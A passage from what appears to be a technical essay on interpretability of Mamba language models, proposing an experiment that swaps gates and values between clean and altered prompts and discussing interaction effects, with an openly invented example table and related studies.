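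1. Choose two texts of the same length that differ in one or two tokens and have different correct answers, such as two versions of the name prompts used in the indirect-object study.
2. Run the model on both and save every gate and normalisation divisor.
3. Run the altered tokens with the clean gates forced in every layer.
4. Run the clean tokens with the altered gates forced in every layer.
5. Compare the score of the clean answer, for instance its logit minus that of the altered answer, across all four runs.

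Here is an invented result.

| | Clean gates | Altered gates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean values | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Altered values | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The alteration lowers the score by 4.0 in total. Altering only the values lowers it by 2.0, and altering only the gates lowers it by 2.5. These two drops sum to 4.5, which exceeds the total by an interaction of 0.5. The interaction could arise because the altered gates already block some of the clean content, so changing that content has less effect. Kakati and Puhan's rule would divide the interaction equally and assign 1.75 to the values and 2.25 to the gates, but reporting all four scores is better because the division is only a convention.

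Because fixed gates make the model linear, the drop of 2.0 is exactly the sum of the changes along all value paths from the altered tokens. The algebra does not guarantee that this drop is close to the full drop of 4.0, so the real test is to compare the two.

*READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in video models, reports a partial version of this experiment, in which the content of one clip is run through gates recorded on another. Transferring the step sizes, read vectors and write vectors together hardly moved the prediction towards the second clip, but transferring sets that included the output gate did move it. The test used 40 pairs of clips per dataset and one architecture, so the result may not hold for text. It still suggests transferring the output gate separately, because that gate could carry much of the answer itself, in which case fixing it would hide content rather than routing.

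Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, measured an interaction of this kind in a language model. In one analysis, they damaged a prompt about a fact, separately restored a block's original recurrent output, output gate and full output, and subtracted the first two effects from the third. A large effect remained in early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. This remainder is better explained as an interaction between the recurrent output and the gate that multiplies it. They attribute it to the output projection, but that projection is the same fixed matrix in both runs. The recurrent output combines content with step sizes, reads and writes, so this analysis can't separate their effects.

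Holding part of a model fixed can also be informative in transformers. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models choose "an" before "accountant". Strengthening features for the planned word made the correct article more likely. When they froze all the other features, the same intervention had much weaker effects and made the correct article less likely as often as more likely. The planned word therefore influenced the article mainly through intermediate features.

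Crossing combines values and gates that never occur together, so a low score might reflect an unnatural state rather than missing information. One could control for this by exchanging gates between two texts with the same layout and answer. If the score falls there too, the crossed runs are unreliable.

The results would probably differ between tasks, and an average over both tasks would hide the difference. If the name changed in a name prompt is the one the model has to output, value paths could account for most of the drop. In "Harry Potter … Harry", changing the first "Harry" to "Larry" leaves the stored "Potter" largely as it was, but the later "Harry" no longer matches it. Most of the drop should therefore come from the gates, as in the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

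Running the same crossing on a transformer of similar size would provide a benchmark, with its attention patterns, MLP gates and normalisation divisors treated as the gates. If value paths explain as large a share of the drop in Mamba as in the transformer, fixed gates would be about as useful as frozen attention, which has led to discoveries despite what it leaves out. The framework would also remain useful if the gate effect were large but came mostly from a few identifiable gates, such as one head's step size at a full stop, because an analyst could trace those separately.

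The explanation would fail if, on ordinary text, most of the drop came from gates spread over many heads and layers, if the interaction were as large as the separate effects, or if forcing the clean gates often moved the score in the wrong direction. In any of these cases, the value paths would still add up to the output on each text, but they would not reliably predict what the model does when the text changes.
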